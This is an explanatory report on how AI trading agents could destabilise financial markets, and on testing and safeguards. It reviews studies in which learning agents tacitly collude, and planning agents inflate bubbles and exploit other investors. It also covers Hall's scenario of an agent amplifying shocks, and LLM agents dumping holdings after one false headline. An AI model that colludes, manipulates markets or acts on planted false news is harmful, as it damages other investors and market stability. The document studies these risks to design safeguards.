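Price bubbles are a natural test of whether agents draw one another into overpaying, since human traders reliably produce bubbles in the laboratory. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a standard design with 30 trading rounds. In each round, a share pays 0.4 or 1 and cash earns 5 percent interest. At the end, each share is converted to 14 in cash. The average payment is 0.7, which is 5 percent of 14, so a share is worth 14 throughout.

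They ran 19 markets with people and three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the same model in each. The table gives the typical distance between the price and 14, calculated as the square root of the mean squared error that the paper reports.

| Traders | Typical distance from value |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 |
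| Grok-2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 |
| People | 20.7 |

Even the worst model stayed much closer to the value than people did. Grok-2 and Mistral produced small bubbles that burst, GPT-3.5 pushed prices up without a crash, and Gemini priced the share too low before correcting itself. Henning and colleagues also ran three mixed markets with four copies of each model. Two stayed close to the value, but the third had a clear bubble, though smaller than is usual among people. So mixing models did not guarantee stability, even though some of those models priced the share almost perfectly on their own.

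The instructions gave every agent the payments, the interest rate and the final price of 14, which was all it needed to calculate the value. The experiment therefore shows what happens when agents share correct information and the right answer is easy to find. Henning and colleagues also found less variety in the models' trading strategies than in people's. This lack of variety does no harm while the common strategy is right, but it leaves fewer traders to take the other side when that strategy is wrong.

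Other market designs give less reassuring results. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) examined double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both post offers. Prices and trades approached the competitive equilibrium less well with language models than with people, and the models differed greatly from one another. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of language-model trading agents, reports that the TwinMarket simulator ran up to 1,000 investor agents, and that optimism spread among them and produced self-fulfilling bubbles. Unlike the agents of Henning and colleagues, TwinMarket's agents receive social signals, which gives them another way to mislead one another.

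### Agents that do as they are told

Copies of one model can behave very differently if their clients give them different jobs. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built an order-book market in which GPT-4o played value investors, trend followers, market makers and other types of trader. A sentence or two of instructions defined most types. The agents kept to their assigned strategies even when this lost them money. Lopez-Lira concludes that the objective of language models is to follow instructions accurately, not to maximise profit for its own sake.

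Lopez-Lira varied the ratio of price to value from 0.1 to 3.5 while holding everything else constant. Value investors bought when the price was below value and sold when it was above, while trend followers paid less attention to the ratio. An analyst can use the same method to find the price at which each agent switches from buying to selling. If most of them switch at almost the same price, a small price rise can turn many buyers into sellers.

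The mix of instructions can also skew prices across a whole market. In two of Lopez-Lira's simulations, eight agents traded a share worth $28 for 15 rounds. When the price started at $14, it rose towards $28. When it started at $56, it stayed far above $28. Lopez-Lira takes this as a sign that the agents correct low prices better than high ones. But two of the eight agents were instructed to be optimistic and none to be pessimistic, and the rules prevented agents from selling shares they did not own. Either could explain the difference without any bias in the model itself.

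### Which conditions decide the outcome

These findings conflict less than they first appear to, because the experiments gave agents different information, instructions and jobs.

In Hansen and Lee's experiment, each trader's signal was right or wrong independently of the others, given the asset's value. Suppose 100 agents act on independent signals that are each right 70 percent of the time. About 70 will trade in the right direction, and the chance that half or more are wrong is below one in 10,000. If all 100 read the same signal instead, they all trade in the same direction, and 30 percent of the time they are all wrong. No agent copies another in either case. Low herding in the laboratory is therefore compatible with the large shared errors that Ross and colleagues found. Hansen and Lee warn that traders who use AI to interpret news may receive more similar signals.

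Agents ignored the crowd until they were given a prompt stating when following it would be profitable, and they traded on a false value when instructed to in the comments. Since language models follow such instructions closely, a change in one widely used prompt could alter the behaviour of thousands of accounts overnight. An analyst should repeat the test after every such change.

Variety in the agents' jobs can protect a market, but only while every group can keep trading. Suppose 50 agents follow trends and 50 trade against them, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group and −0.8 between the groups. Because the two groups offset each other, the average correlation is slightly below zero and the effective number is 500, more than the actual 100 agents. If the agents that trade against trends run out of cash, the remaining 50 have an effective number of 1.2. The analyst should therefore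 recalculate the effective number with each group removed in turn.

Variety in clients' finances also matters. In Ross and colleagues' simulated markets, different models behaved alike mainly because all agents started with the same portfolio, so they ran out of cash or shares at similar times. Using models from several companies may therefore help less than it seems.

To find out which condition matters most for a given population, an analyst can run the test four times, once for each combination of accurate or false news with either one standard instruction or the clients' own instructions. If the correlation under false news drops sharply when the agents receive their own clients' instructions, variety among clients provides real protection. If it stays high, the shared news or the models' shared habits outweigh the differences between clients. The clients' instructions may vary less than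 their number suggests, since thousands of people could ask for little more than a good return at moderate risk.

### What nobody has tested at realistic scale

The markets in these experiments were small. Lopez-Lira used eight agents in the simulations above, and Henning and colleagues used 20 or 24. Ross and colleagues say that the effect of population size still needs testing, and Xia and colleagues found no adequate studies of the combined effect of large numbers of trading agents on a market. Larger simulations, such as TwinMarket and the 400-agent market of Wang and Saxena, do not reproduce a real population of clients with their own instructions, debts and loss limits.

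These experiments also left several combinations untested. Ross and colleagues gave misleading news to one model at a time, so they did not test whether a mixture of models would resist it. None of the experiments on herding and bubbles tested shared false news together with market makers that could withdraw, although that combination is the most relevant to a sudden loss of buyers. Hansen and Lee assumed that the people and AI in their mixed markets would not change their behaviour in response to each other.

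Evidence from live trading would be more informative than another simulation. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* notes that suitable measures already exist, including one by Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny of whether traders crowd onto the same side of a stock more often than chance would explain. None of the studies in the survey had applied such a measure to agents in a live market, or recorded coordination between agents of different firms. A broker with many agent accounts could calculate the measure from its own trading records, but detecting similar behavior across brokers would require the brokers to share data or report it to a regulator.

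## Testing whether learning agents find harmful strategies

Agents that share no model, news or instructions can still come to act together if they learn from trading with one another. Each agent tries different actions and repeats those that raise its own profit. Because they are all learning at once, they can settle into a pattern that harms the market, even though nobody designed it and the agents never communicated.

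### Two market makers learning to price

Suppose two market makers sell shares worth $100 each. In each round, customers buy 1,000 shares from whichever charges less, or 500 from each if the prices are equal. Each market maker can charge $100.10 or $100.06. The table gives their profits in dollars.

| | B charges $100.10 | B charges $100.06 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges $100.10** | A 50, B 50 | A 0, B 60 |
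| **A charges $100.06** | A 60, B 0 | A 30, B 30 |

In a single round, the lower price is better whatever the other does, so competitors should earn $30 each.

Now suppose both use Q-learning, a common form of learning by trial and error. The agent keeps a table with an estimated long-term value for each action in each situation, and after every round it updates one entry:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + ρ × best entry in the next situation)

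Here α is the weight on the latest round and ρ is the weight on the future. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry but sometimes tries one at random, and it does so less often over time.

If the agents remember the last round's prices, they may learn to charge $100.10 after a round of equal prices and $100.06 after a round of unequal ones. With ρ at 0.95, charging the high price forever is worth 50/0.05 = $1,000. An agent that undercuts the other earns $60 at once, but both then charge the low price for a round, earning $30 each, before returning to the high one. Undercutting is therefore worth 60 + 0.95 × 30 + 0.95² × 1,000, or about $991. The low price in the second round works as a punishment, although each agent stores only a value of 1,000 for keeping the high price and 991 for undercutting.

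Agents without any memory can reach the same prices by failing to explore. Suppose each agent recorded a profit of $30 for the low price when both charged it. Later, both happened to try the high price at about the same time, and each recorded $50. An agent that undercut the other would now earn $60, but its recorded profit for the low price is still $30, so neither agent tries that price again. Winston Dou, a finance professor at the Wharton School, told Fortune (2025) that if all the machines trade in a "sub-optimal" way, they can all make a profit.

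Colliard, Foucault and Lovo studied learning market makers that had no memory of this kind, according to *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025). The market makers learned to protect themselves against better-informed customers, but their spreads stayed wider than competition would allow. The excess shrank when more market makers competed and when customers were better informed. An analyst should therefore compare a learned spread with the competitive spread under the same conditions. If the competitive spread rises from 4 to 10 cents in a turbulent market and the learned spread rises from 9 to 13, customers pay more, but the excess has fallen from 5 cents to 3.

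### Traders who hold back

Dou and colleagues studied speculators instead of market makers. In each round of their simulated market, two Q-learning agents see an asset's true value before they trade it. The asset expires at the end of the round, and a new one replaces it. Other traders place random orders. "Information-insensitive" investors, such as pension funds hedging a risk, ignore the news and buy more when the price is below the asset's usual value. A market maker sets the price, weighing the cost of holding inventory against the error in the price.

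These speculators collude by trading less. Suppose an asset is usually worth $100, both speculators know that it is now worth $112, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1. By the formulas in the paper, two competitors would each buy 4,000 shares. The price would rise to $108 and each would earn $16,000. If they colluded, each would buy 3,000 shares, the price would rise only to $106, and each would earn $18,000. But a speculator that bought 4,000 while the other bought 3,000 would earn $20,000, so each has a reason to cheat.

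The simulated agents learned to keep their orders small in two ways. In one, which appeared when there was little random trading and many information-insensitive investors, each agent used the last price to check whether the other had kept its orders small. In the example, a price of $106 means that both did, while $107 means that one bought too much. After an unusually large price move, both traded aggressively for a while and then returned to smaller orders.

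Dou and colleagues explain how agents with no notion of strategy arrive at this. Aggressive trading looks best early on, while the other agent is still acting largely at random. Once both trade aggressively, their profits fall, and so do the values they have recorded for aggressive trades. Through occasional trials, the agents then find that smaller orders earn more after rounds in which the price moved only moderately. Smaller orders lead to more such rounds, which sustains the pattern.

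This kind of policing fails if random orders move the price by several dollars, because a price of $107 is then not evidence of cheating. It also fails when there are few information-insensitive investors. The market maker then sets the price mainly by inferring information from the orders, so speculators have to trade cautiously to hide what they know, and the price reveals too little about either speculator.

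In many such markets, the agents held back anyway because of a bias in how they learned. A large purchase can lose a lot of money if random traders happen to buy at the same time and push the price above the asset's value. The agent then lowers its estimate of how profitable large purchases are and stops making them, so the estimate never recovers. After a lucky result, it keeps making them, and later results correct the overestimate. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and the agents gradually stop trading aggressively. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a paper for a European Central Bank forum, shows that profits were above the competitive level when random trading was low and when it was high, but not in between.

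Both kinds of collusion made prices less accurate and markets less liquid. In the example, the price stops $6 short of the true value instead of $4. Dou and colleagues measure how informative prices are by the ratio of the variance of informed orders to that of random ones. Cutting informed orders from 8,000 shares to 6,000 lowers this ratio by 44 percent. They measure liquidity by how little a random order changes the market maker's holding.

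None of this is a sudden failure, but a market maker that has to keep more of each random order reaches its inventory cap sooner, which leaves the market less able to absorb a large sale.

### Agents that plan

Agents that look ahead can do more damage. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes learning agents with a planning module that lets them anticipate how a trade today will change the market later. Goldstein, who wrote the study with Dou and Ji, contrasts them with the earlier agents, which only reacted to past results.

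The planning agents profit from positive-feedback investors, who buy after a rise and sell after a fall. The trend followers in earlier models do both, and an agent with a loss limit sells after a fall. The market also has arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but face constraints that keep them from fully correcting it.

To see how this can pay, suppose good news raises a share's value from $100 to $104, and every 1,000 shares traded moves the price by $1.

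| Trade | Shares | Price moves | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed agents buy | 6,000 | $100 to $106 | $103.00 |
| Feedback investors buy | 3,000 | $106 to $109 | $107.50 |
| Informed agents sell | 6,000 | $109 to $103 | $106.00 |
| Feedback investors sell | 3,000 | $103 to $100 | $101.50 |

The informed agents gain $18,000, exactly what the feedback investors lose. Without feedback investors, the informed agents would have bought and sold at the same average price and gained nothing.

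Keeping such a scheme going is harder than just holding back. When the price reaches $109, two informed agents with 3,000 shares each both want to sell first, because the first seller would gain $13,500 and the second only $4,500. If each expects the other to sell early, the bubble may never form. Dou identifies this as one of two obstacles. The other is that agents can hardly punish a partner for cheating if no large bubble appears. In the simulations, the agents overcame both obstacles with a more elaborate set of price triggers, again without communicating.

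The agents settled on these strategies when feedback trading was strong. The example suggests two reasons why this makes a market fragile. First, manipulation is most profitable where the loop gain is already high. If the feedback investors had bought and sold only 1,000 shares, the informed agents would have gained $6,000 instead of $18,000. Second, the agents sell together at the top, when feedback investors hold the most shares and are about to sell too. In slides for the same forum, Goldstein (2026) calls the result a "crash-like reversal". The agents can also create a downward bubble by pushing the price too low before buying back.

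### Jonathan Hall's warning

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, described a similar danger before this work appeared. In his speech *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), he imagines two trading agents built on neural networks. "Val" trades on what assets are worth, and Hall's main worry about it is that many such agents would become alike and brittle. "Flo" predicts what other traders will do, including those whose limits will soon force them to sell.

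Flo may find that sudden shifts in supply and demand are profitable, and Hall asks why it would not then try to make them larger or more likely. At the extreme, it could learn that an unstable market is the most profitable and begin to amplify any outside shock. This behaviour might appear only when a shock hit. Hall adds that human traders already have this incentive, which rules against market abuse are meant to restrain.

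Hall presented this as a thought experiment about future agents, not something he saw in markets. The planning study gives an example in a simulation, where agents do not need to wait for a crisis because they can inflate an ordinary piece of news.

His public assessment has since become more urgent. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the provision of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The same month, his committee examined interacting agents in its assessment of financial stability, including agents at different institutions responding to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns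 over autonomous financial AI*). Both 2026 articles report warnings about what agents could do, and neither describes a case in which they have done it.

### Would this happen in a real market?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", asking how it can exist without an agreement or intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion as behaviour in which agents earn more than competitors would, and each could gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense. They concede that the learning bias might not qualify as collusion under the definition in an influential earlier study. Whether the behaviour counts as collusion matters legally, but it reduces liquidity by the same amount either way.

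Slow learning is a more serious problem. The simulated speculators needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round per second during US trading hours, that would take from about three years to about 8,000 years. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train such agents in simulated markets before using them. This answers the objection about time, but a firm's simulator relies on the firm's guess about how its rivals behave, so an agent may learn to cooperate with simulated rivals unlike those it will face in the real market.

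The simulated market was also very simple, with two speculators, 15 possible order sizes and an asset that lasted one round. Goldstein argues that laboratory results carry over better for AI agents than for people, because the agents do not know whether they are in a laboratory. But real markets differ from the simulated one in other ways. For instance, feedback investors who lose money in every bubble might eventually change their rule or run out of money. Goldstein also notes that researchers lack data on which traders use which algorithms, which makes the results hard to check against real trading. The best field evidence comes from outside finance. German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms had higher margins.

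Rivals could also break up the collusion. If two speculators keep buying 3,000 shares each, a newcomer with the same information does best to buy 3,000 as well. The price then rises to $109 and each earns $9,000, the same outcome as if all three competed. Consistent with this, Dou and colleagues found less collusion when there were more speculators. But the newcomer needs equally good information, and if it also learns by trial and error, it may learn to buy less. If all three bought only 2,000 shares each, they would each earn $12,000.

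It is less clear how much the results depend on the algorithm. Collusion persisted when Dou and colleagues varied the agents' learning speed, gave them different speeds, let them choose their own speeds, and replaced the market maker with a Q-learning agent. But these are all versions of one method, and adding planning made the agents create bubbles instead of trading too little. The results may not apply well to language models that follow a client's instructions and do not learn from their profits. Fine-tuning such a model on trading profits would make it more like the agents in these studies.

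### How to test a population

The analyst first needs two benchmarks, the profit of competitors and the profit of a cartel. In the speculators' example these are $16,000 and $18,000. The degree of collusion is then

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit),

so agents that earn $17,500 each score 0.75. If no formula gives the competitive profit, the analyst can let each agent in turn switch to its best response for a single round, and repeat this until none gains by switching.

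Next, the agents should train until their strategies stop changing. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 separate sessions per experiment and waited in each until no agent's strategy had changed for a million rounds. Stopping early can hide the problem, since their agents traded aggressively for a while before they learned to hold back.

A high score does not show how the agents sustain their profits. To find out, the analyst can switch off learning, force one agent to deviate for one round, and compare the result with a run that has the same random draws but no deviation. Suppose market maker A is forced to cut its price from $100.10 to $100.06. If B also cuts its price in the next round and both later return to $100.10, the agents have learned to punish. If B does nothing and A earns an extra $10, they have probably failed to explore. Repeating the test with learning switched on is also useful,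 because even an agent without memory will eventually cut its price if it keeps losing customers. In a noisy market, the analyst has to average over many forced deviations.

To test whether the collusion would survive outside the training run, the analyst can pair agents from different sessions. This is closer to what happens when rival firms train their agents separately. If the extra profit disappears, each agent had learned a habit that worked only with its old partner. The analyst should then let the new pair keep learning. If they regain the extra profit within a few thousand rounds, slow initial training offers little protection against collusion.

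Planning agents need further checks, since a high profit could come from good information or from manipulation. The analyst can gradually weaken the feedback investors' reactions and see whether the price stays closer to the asset's value and the agents' profits fall. To test for the behaviour that Hall fears, the analyst can apply the same shock to two markets, one of which has many sellers with loss limits just below the current price. If an agent that can detect those sellers sells more in that market, it may have learned to trigger their sales, or it may be protecting itself from a fall it expects. An agent that starts with no shares, bets on a fall and buys back after the forced sales is more clearly exploiting those sellers.

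These tests are informative only if training included enough crashes. A tabular Q-learning agent updates its value estimates only for situations it encounters, so one trained in calm markets still has nearly its starting estimates for a crash. It could pass every test on an ordinary day and then act almost arbitrarily when prices collapse.

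## Choosing safeguards and testing them

Each safeguard interrupts a particular step in a sudden loss of buyers, so an analyst who has traced how a given population of agents could fail can already rule out some safeguards.

| Safeguard | Step it interrupts | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on each agent | A bad decision becomes a large order | The client cannot sell when selling is right | The limit itself forces sales, or stops buyers as well |
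| Variety among agents | Many agents act at once | Some clients get a slightly different rule from the one they chose | The agents differ in something that does not matter |
| Slower or staggered sales | Orders outrun buyers | Clients hold falling shares for longer | Faster traders sell ahead of the agents |
| Market-wide pauses | One round of selling sets off the next | Nobody can trade, even to raise urgent cash | Traders rush to sell before the pause |
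| Obligations on market makers | Offers to buy disappear | Market makers want payment for the risk | Token offers, or exemptions in a crisis |
| Changed objectives | Each agent gains by selling first | Clients pay for a benefit to others | A principal changes the objective back |

### Limits that the model cannot override

Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents that run on language models. None described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to reason. Seven came with code, but none of that code enforced limits on losses or holdings independently of the model. An instruction in the prompt is a poor substitute, because whatever misleads the model may also lead it to ignore the instruction.

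To measure how much harm these gaps could do, Wang and Saxena recorded how three models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google traded a single position, then filled a simulated market with hundreds of agents that made decisions the same way. In this market, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2 percent to 17.3 percent without any attacker. In another experiment, the agents read one false headline. All three models sold everything they held, and with 400 agents the market crashed in every run. Each agent sold its whole position in one order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle.

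Limit Up-Limit Down, the rule that pauses trading in individual US shares, was not triggered in any of 300 false-headline runs. The rule sets a band around the average price of the previous five minutes and pauses trading if offers stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. A shorter fall does not trigger a pause, which may explain the result. Two controls outside the model, an automatic halt that froze orders without the model's input and hard loss limits, removed both effects. This held across 15 variations of the simulation.

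The result does not support every kind of loss limit. A rule to sell everything after a 5 percent fall started the trouble among the three programs in the opening example. A rule that blocks large orders, or stops an agent from trading after a set loss, restricts selling instead. The limits in the simulation were presumably of this second kind, since a forced sale could hardly restrain agents that were already selling everything.

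Halts can also backfire if they apply to buyers. According to the official account of the 2010 Flash Crash, many firms' automated systems paused when prices fell sharply, which removed offers to buy just when sellers needed them. So a halt that suits a savings agent may be harmful in a market maker's program.

Freezing a selling agent costs its client money when the bad news is true. Suppose an agent would have sold 600 shares at $97, but a freeze stops it from selling until the price has fallen to $92. The delay costs the client $3,000. A short freeze followed by a check of the news limits this loss, provided a person or system is ready to do the check.

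### A model of AI wealth advisers

Kohli compared several safeguards in the earlier model of AI agents that manage savings. Each client owns cash and up to 20 different shares, and each agent relies on one of several companies' language models. Every simulated day has four steps:

1. Each agent forms an opinion of every share. Part of the opinion is common to all the language models, part is specific to one model and part to the client. Recent price rises make it more favourable.
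2. If the client talks to the agent that day, the agent updates the client's target portfolio. Clients are more likely to do so after a large market move.
3. An automatic risk check runs for every client. Half of the agents reduce their clients' shareholdings when volatility exceeds a target. In addition, 30 percent have a drawdown rule, which halves the holdings when the portfolio is more than 15 percent below its peak and restores them when the gap has shrunk to half that size.
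4. The agents trade at once, and their combined orders move prices by the square-root law. The effect fades by about 5 percent a day as new buyers and sellers arrive.

The simulated agents follow formulas and are not language models. Kohli based the similarity of their opinions partly on the study by Ross and colleagues, and the companies' market shares on chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5 percent. The underlying share prices come from 8,312 days of real returns on 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022. The agents turn over their holdings about once a year, close to the rate earlier research found for US households. Nobody knows what share of the market such agents manage, so Kohli varied it from 1 to 15 percent and used 5 percent as the main case.

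The main measure is tail selling, the five-day price fall that the agents cause in the worst 1 percent of periods. It was 1.5 to 1.9 times as large with these agents as with older automated advisers that held the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month, on staggered dates. Annual volatility barely changed, rising from 19.5 percent without the agents to 19.7 percent even when they managed 15 percent of the market, so a supervisor who watched only volatility would miss the danger.

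### What reduced the selling

Kohli tested each safeguard with the same clients, opinions and underlying prices as in the unprotected market. The table shows the change in tail selling and in client welfare, measured as yearly return after trading costs and an allowance for risk.

| Change to the agents | Tail selling | Client welfare, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equally large model providers | +0.2% | +0.03 |
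| Much more personalised opinions | +6% | +0.41 |
| Strong random noise in opinions | +12% | −2.26 |
| Sales and purchases spread over five days | −24% | +0.40 |
| Participation limit | −35% | 0.00 |
| Varied risk rules | −52% | −0.02 |
| The last three together | −63% | +0.36 |

The varied rules gave agents different volatility targets, memory lengths for past volatility and drawdown thresholds. Once the agents' total trading passed 20 percent of a day's volume, the participation limit capped it at 10 percent. The limit applied on 14.6 percent of days when used alone, but on only 0.7 percent when combined with the other two safeguards, because they had already prevented most large waves of orders.

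The effects of the three successful safeguards overlap. If they had been independent, the safeguards together would have left 0.76 × 0.65 × 0.48 of the tail selling, a cut of about 76 percent instead of 63 percent. Varied rules alone achieved most of the reduction, so they would be the natural choice for a platform that could make only one change.

Using ten providers made no difference to market-wide selling, because the selling came from the risk rules, which reacted to the same volatility whichever model an agent used. The agents' opinions mostly led them to move money between shares. Random noise in those opinions did harm instead of helping, because it made the agents turn over their portfolios more than eleven times a year.

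Spreading agents across providers helped when only one provider failed. In a test where false information reached the agents of a single provider, prices fell by 1.05 percent if that provider served 80 percent of the agents and by 0.19 percent if it served 10 percent. When the false information reached every provider, having ten providers gave no protection, but the combined safeguards still roughly halved the fall, from 1.22 to 0.64 percent.

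Which safeguard works best depends on the rule that makes agents sell. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the targets cut tail selling by 65 percent, and spreading sales over five days cut it by 19 percent. When every agent had a drawdown rule, spreading sales cut tail selling by 34 percent, and varying the thresholds cut it by only 8 percent, which could have been chance. Volatility targets react mostly to market-wide turbulence, which slower selling cannot remove. Drawdown rules produce large sudden sales, which spreading breaks up. Varying their thresholds adds little because clients with different portfolios already reach them at different times.

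The 63 percent reduction applies only to the part of a fall that the agents cause. If the agents would have turned a 10 percent fall into a 12 percent fall, the safeguards would limit it to about 10.7 percent. In the model, the reduction stayed between 59 and 70 percent under 14 alternative assumptions. The gain in client welfare was not robust, so it is safer to conclude that the safeguards cost clients little than that they make clients richer.

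Kohli's market has no traders who notice a five-day sale on the first day and sell ahead of it. Such traders could make staged sales much more expensive. Kohli did test what happens if liquidity shrinks further in turbulent periods. In the most severe version, one of three unprotected markets collapsed, while all three with the combined safeguards survived.

### Replaying past crashes

Kohli also added the agents to the real price history of seven market falls. In the 2020 fall, the 20 shares lost 39.7 percent without the agents. Agents managing 10 percent of the market deepened the fall by 8.58 percentage points. With the combined safeguards, they deepened it by 2.52 points, but the margin of error was 2.63 points either way because each replay had only three runs.

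In the fall of 2008, the agents sold early, which brought part of the decline forward, and bought again before the lowest point as volatility subsided. At one stage they had pushed prices down by 6 percent, but the final low was about 1.5 percentage points less deep than without them. The pattern in 2022 was similar. These agents are therefore most dangerous in fast crashes, and an analyst who tested them only on long declines could find them harmless or even helpful.

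### An index of fragility

A supervisor cannot see every agent's rules, so Kohli proposes an index that needs only totals and public prices:

index = impact factor × daily volatility × √(size of agents' orders) / (1 − loop gain).

The impact factor describes how strongly orders move prices, and brokers already estimate it from their trades. Order size is the standard deviation of the agents' daily net purchases, divided by the market's daily volume. Suppose the impact factor is 1, volatility is 1%, orders are typically 4% of volume and the loop gain is near zero. The index is then 1% × √0.04 = 0.2%. If orders grow to 16% of volume, the index doubles to 0.4%. A further calculation turns the index into a forecast of tail selling, which rises almost in proportion to the index.

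Kohli tested the index on 240 simulated markets with randomly chosen features, using the first half of each market's history to forecast the second. In markets not used for fitting, the index explained 56 percent of the variation in tail selling. The agents' share of the market explained 23 percent, and the concentration of model providers explained none of it.

These markets all came from the same model, so the test does not show that the index would work on real ones. The average error was 39 basis points, compared with tail selling of 87 basis points in the median market. A supervisor would have to re-estimate the forecast once real data on agents' orders existed. The index also measures selling across the whole market, so it would miss agents crowding into a few shares.

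Platforms could supply the totals without revealing any client's trades by encrypting clients' orders before adding them up and including a little random noise. With ten million clients, a participation limit based on such totals worked as well as one based on exact figures. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise made the limit apply on an extra 23 percent of days.

### Pauses and the rush to sell first

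A trading pause gives buyers time to arrive and people time to check the news. Prices recovered just after the five-second pause in the 2010 flash crash. But traders who see a pause coming also have a reason to sell before it starts.

Suppose a share has fallen from $100 to $95 and the exchange will pause trading at $93. An agent that must sell today can get $95 now. If it waits, it expects to get $96 if the price recovers, but only $91 after the market reopens if trading pauses. If the chance of a pause is *q*, waiting is worth 96 − 5*q* dollars on average, so the agent should sell now if *q* is above 20 percent. If the exchange did not pause trading, the agent could sell at $93 as the price fell, and the threshold would be 33 percent. Every agent that sells early also pushes the price towards $93 and makes a pause more likely for the others.

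The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described this effect in theory in 1994, and it may have occurred in China in January 2016. A new rule there paused trading when the main share index fell 5 percent and closed the market for the day at 7 percent. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended the rule, saying the rule had drawn prices towards the thresholds. Prices might have fallen anyway, but the rule did not calm the market.

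Funds have the same problem. Some US money market funds could suspend withdrawals once the assets they could quickly turn into cash fell below 30 percent of the total. In March 2020, investors withdrew their money faster as funds approached that threshold. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) removed the power to suspend withdrawals in this way in 2023.

The rush depends on the price traders expect after the pause. If a reopening auction reliably attracts buyers and the agent expects $94 instead of $91, it should wait unless *q* is above 50 percent. A simulation can test this only if its agents know the rule and can change their behaviour, unlike those in the Bank of England's model of flash episodes.

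A pause may also come too late. The US stops all share trading after a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500, and Kohli included this rule in every simulation. It began to matter only in an especially harsh version, where it applied on 0.32 percent of days.

### Keeping market makers in the market

An exchange can require market makers to keep buying as prices fall, but this may be expensive for them. Suppose a market maker has to buy 1,000 shares at each whole dollar from $99 down to $95. It then owns 5,000 shares at an average price of $97, and loses $35,000 if the price drops to $90. At a profit of 10 cents a share, it would have to trade 350,000 shares on ordinary days to recover the loss. Exchanges can compensate market makers with lower fees. If the compensation is too small, some will leave, which makes the market thinner even on ordinary days.

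Market makers may also meet an obligation to quote prices without offering realistic ones. Before the 2010 crash, some US market makers kept offers to buy at a cent a share, which nobody expected to trade unless other offers vanished. The SEC banned such offers later that year. European Union rules require firms that make markets with algorithms to quote prices for at least half of the trading day, but the duty doesn't apply in exceptional circumstances, including extreme volatility, so it can lapse when it is most useful.

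Even a strict obligation mostly buys time, because slower investors eventually have to take the shares, as in Bookstaber and Paddrik's model.

### Changing what the agents aim at

Agents that count some of the harm they do to others have less reason to sell first. In the earlier game between two sellers, an agent's sale costs the other client $390 if the other agent keeps its shares and $165 if both agents sell. An agent that gives these losses half weight sells only if it estimates that the chance of the other selling is above 76 percent, compared with 27 percent for an agent that ignores them.

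The bad equilibrium, in which both agents sell, still exists, because an agent that is sure the other will sell does better to sell too, unless it gives the other client's money the same weight as its own client's. The cost also falls on the clients of restrained agents, while unrestrained rivals benefit from the steadier price. An adviser with a legal duty to its own client may not be free to accept such an objective.

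### Rules in force and ideas under study

| Measure | Where | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause after a 7 percent market fall | US | In force |
| Price bands and pauses for single shares | US | In force |
| Automatic checks on orders before they reach an exchange | US | In force |
| Ability to cancel all of an algorithm's orders at once | EU | In force |
| Practices for responsible use of AI | Financial Stability Board | Not legally binding |
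| Market-wide stop for faulty AI models | UK | Under study |
| Public policy goals in agents' objectives | UK | Under study |

Current rules apply to automated trading in general and largely predate language-model agents. They also apply to one order, firm or price at a time, so if 400 clients' agents each send an acceptable order in the same second, a broker's checks may pass all of them.

The Bank of England has gone furthest in discussing what might fill this gap. Its *Financial Stability in Focus* warned in April 2025 that trading informed by AI could lead firms to act together in ways that reduce stability. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that a year later the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, citing its scenario analysis and simulations, including work on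 herding.

In June 2026, Breeden raised the possibility of guardrails such as circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She also suggested exploring whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. Both ideas are research questions, to be studied partly through Project Logos, rather than proposed rules. She acknowledged that existing frameworks were not built for autonomous agents and that a human could not realistically approve everything they do.

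The July 2026 issue of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* raises the question of whether regulators have the indicators and powers to notice and contain what many agents do together. For example, nobody could use a market-wide kill switch to stop faulty agents without knowing which orders are theirs.

The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* says that recent incidents further illustrated how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. Business Quarter reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, but warned that agents could cause harm even when each one worked as intended. The committee wants safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. In an October survey of UK financial firms, 46 percent of respondents to the full questionnaire had agents that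 could act within defined restrictions, 22 percent had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all uses of agents, not just trading.

In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board consulted on sound practices for adopting AI. Business Quarter lists 12 practices, including management oversight, testing and incident handling. These could make individual firms more careful, but a firm can follow all of them and still own agents that sell at the same time as everyone else's.

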